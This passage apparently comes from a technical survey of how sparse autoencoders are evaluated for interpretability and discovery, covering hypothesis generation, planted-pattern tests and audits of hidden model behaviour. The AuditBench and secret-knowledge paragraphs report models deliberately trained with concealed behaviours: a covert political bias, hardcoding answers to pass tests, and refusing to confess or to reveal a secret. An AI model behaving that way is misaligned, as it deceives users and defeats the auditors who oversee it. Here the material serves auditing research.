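*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves a link of this kind. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects latents that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, and has a language model describe each one. The description serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

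Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent is active on a text, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text fits the description, and $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictive value of the latent is

$$S(Z)=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]\,\bigr|$$

and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same for the description. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. Movva and colleagues prove that

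$$S(\hat{Z})\ge S(Z)-\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Suppose headlines that activate a latent beat an alternative headline 70% of the time, and other headlines do so 40% of the time, so $S(Z)$ is 0.30. The latent is active on 5% of headlines, and its description also fits 5%. If precision and recall are both 0.90, $\delta$ is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and the description must have a predictive value of at least 0.19. If they are both 0.65, $\delta$ is about 0.37, which is larger than $S(Z)$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the description has any predictive value.

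The theorem applies to the latents someone has selected, but an SAE's average interpretability score covers a random sample of latents, and van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for individual latents are hard to reproduce. A good description also doesn't guarantee that a latent can be used for steering. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, the SAE's interpretability score stayed the same even though the latents' directions were wrong.

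Topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics, are an earlier example of fit and interpretability differing. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They measured how well each model predicted the words in unseen articles. Then they asked people to find an intruder among a topic's most probable words, and to pick out which of four topics didn't belong to an article. In five of six comparisons, the correlated topic model gave the best average rank to the words that actually appeared, but people generally did worst on its topics. The test may have put this model at a disadvantage, because an intruder is harder to spot if it comes from a closely correlated topic, but better predictive fit still did not make the topics more interpretable.

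### Concepts that nobody labelled

SAEBench's probing tests all start with a concept that someone has chosen and labelled. They give an SAE no credit for a latent that responds to something nobody thought to label, although finding such things is one of the main reasons to train SAEs. Adding more labelled datasets doesn't solve this problem.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains why the evidence on SAEs seems contradictory. SAEs have lost to simpler methods in detection, steering and unlearning, where the user starts with a concept. In other tasks, the user is looking for a concept, such as whatever makes people click on a headline. The concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the user didn't know beforehand that it was the answer. An SAE helps by reducing the endless possible concepts to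 a list that a computer can search.

A latent's mistakes also do less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines would make a bad detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the right concept. The researcher can then label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two examples, the method for generating hypotheses and a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and others. The study used a close relative of SAEs to examine a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance. Experiments that intervened on the model supported this. A researcher could hardly have prepared a labelled dataset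 for this behaviour.

These examples fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts but don't test it, because neither compares known and unknown versions of the same task. The same five people also wrote both the position paper and the study on hypotheses. Peng and colleagues don't treat the distinction as absolute, and cite some promising results for SAEs on known concepts. They also acknowledge that some people consider known concepts more important, in which case success at discovery is a weaker reason to work on SAEs.

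### Testing discovery

A tester can make discovery a task by hiding an answer from the method and using it only to score what the method finds. In SAEBench's sparse probing, by contrast, labels help to choose the latent.

Movva and colleagues ran such a test to find what predicts clicks on headlines, ratings in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A language model then marked which unseen texts fitted each hypothesis, and a regression tested whether each hypothesis predicted the outcome after controlling for the others. The SAE method produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with at most 24 for three other methods. One of the 45 was that reviews mentioning food safety problems give lower ratings. Nobody had to write a list of correct answers, because the hypotheses were tested against the outcomes. The other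 methods included prompting a language model, and models have improved since, so the SAE's lead may be smaller now.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid ten texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They ran all the texts through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had unrelated descriptions. They measured co-occurrence with a normalised form of pointwise mutual information, the statistic behind many count-based word vectors. The SAE method recovered the planted patterns, while a language model asked to list correlations found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

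Jiang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could identify known differences between collections of texts. A judge scored a latent's description 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The top five latents averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. In a separate task, finding differences between models' answers, the SAE method found larger differences than two language-model methods, which cost two to eight times as much. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) disputes the need for an SAE in this last task, so the old problem of strong baselines already applies to discovery too.

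In these tests, SAEs helped people study collections of text. The results are weaker when the goal is to discover a model's hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

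They did help in one highlighted case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 in 16, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. However, two tools that used only prompts and responses reached 15 in 16. In another case, the latents pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating by hardcoding the answers to test cases.

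Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. They had developed their tools by quickly checking whether the output was informative, because running full investigations for every design choice was impractical. Informative output often failed to improve the investigation, so the problem of proxy metrics also appears in discovery. A more capable agent might have made better use of the latents. The main results also come from a single base model, and the researchers deliberately trained the behaviours into it. Those behaviours may not resemble ones that arise by accident.

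*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with models that keep a secret, such as a particular word. Descriptions of SAE latents helped an auditor more than seeing only the model's inputs and outputs, but other techniques worked better. When asked for the secret directly, the model can refuse without using its knowledge of the secret, so the activations often contain no information about it for an SAE to find.

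These tests answer part of the objection to labelled suites, because the tester doesn't give the method the concept in advance. But a tester can hide only things that someone has already thought of. Predicting real outcomes avoids this limit, though someone exploring a new model may not have an outcome to predict.

### Choosing scores for three users

A researcher comparing SAE architectures can use the sparsity-fidelity curve to rule out a design that loses too much information, but shouldn't use it to choose the best one, because a design such as Matryoshka may give up some reconstruction accuracy for better latents. The researcher should add a test for absorption, sae-probes, and the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but leave out SCR and TPP.

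If the designs are similar, averaging scores over checkpoints reduces noise with little extra compute. In Chanin's comparison of four similar SAEs, the version accounted for 27% of the variance in one-latent sae-probes scores, the training seed for 8% and the checkpoint for 65%. If the checkpoint noise were independent, averaging ten checkpoints would reduce its contribution from 65% to 6.5% of the original variance, and the version's share of the remaining variance would be 27/(27 + 8 + 6.5), or 65%. Researchers should still train each version several times, since a difference between seeds can look like a difference between designs.

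Someone building a detector, for example for harmful requests, has labelled examples and can measure accuracy on new data, including data from different sources, with logistic regression and prompting as baselines. Once those results are in, L0, reconstruction error and SAEBench rankings have no bearing on the choice of method. An SAE may still help to find mislabelled examples or suggest what to look for. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to find the linguistic signs of AI-written text, and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. If people need to understand the detector's decisions, the builder should check the descriptions of the latents it uses on the kind of text it will process, which is much more relevant than the SAE's average description score.

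Intrinsic scores matter more when a person is exploring an unfamiliar model without labels and doesn't know what to look for. The SAE should reconstruct activations well on the kind of text under study, because it can't reveal information it has dropped, and the descriptions should be accurate for the latents the person intends to read. A second SAE trained from a different seed is also useful, since a single one misses some interpretable features. These scores don't measure whether the SAE will lead to a discovery. To test that, the person could plant a few behaviours in copies of the model and ask colleagues to look for them with and without the SAE. The colleagues without it should have good prompting tools, which were harder to beat in AuditBench than ordinary chat. Any explanation the SAE suggests for the real model then needs its own test, such as changing the relevant activations and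 checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
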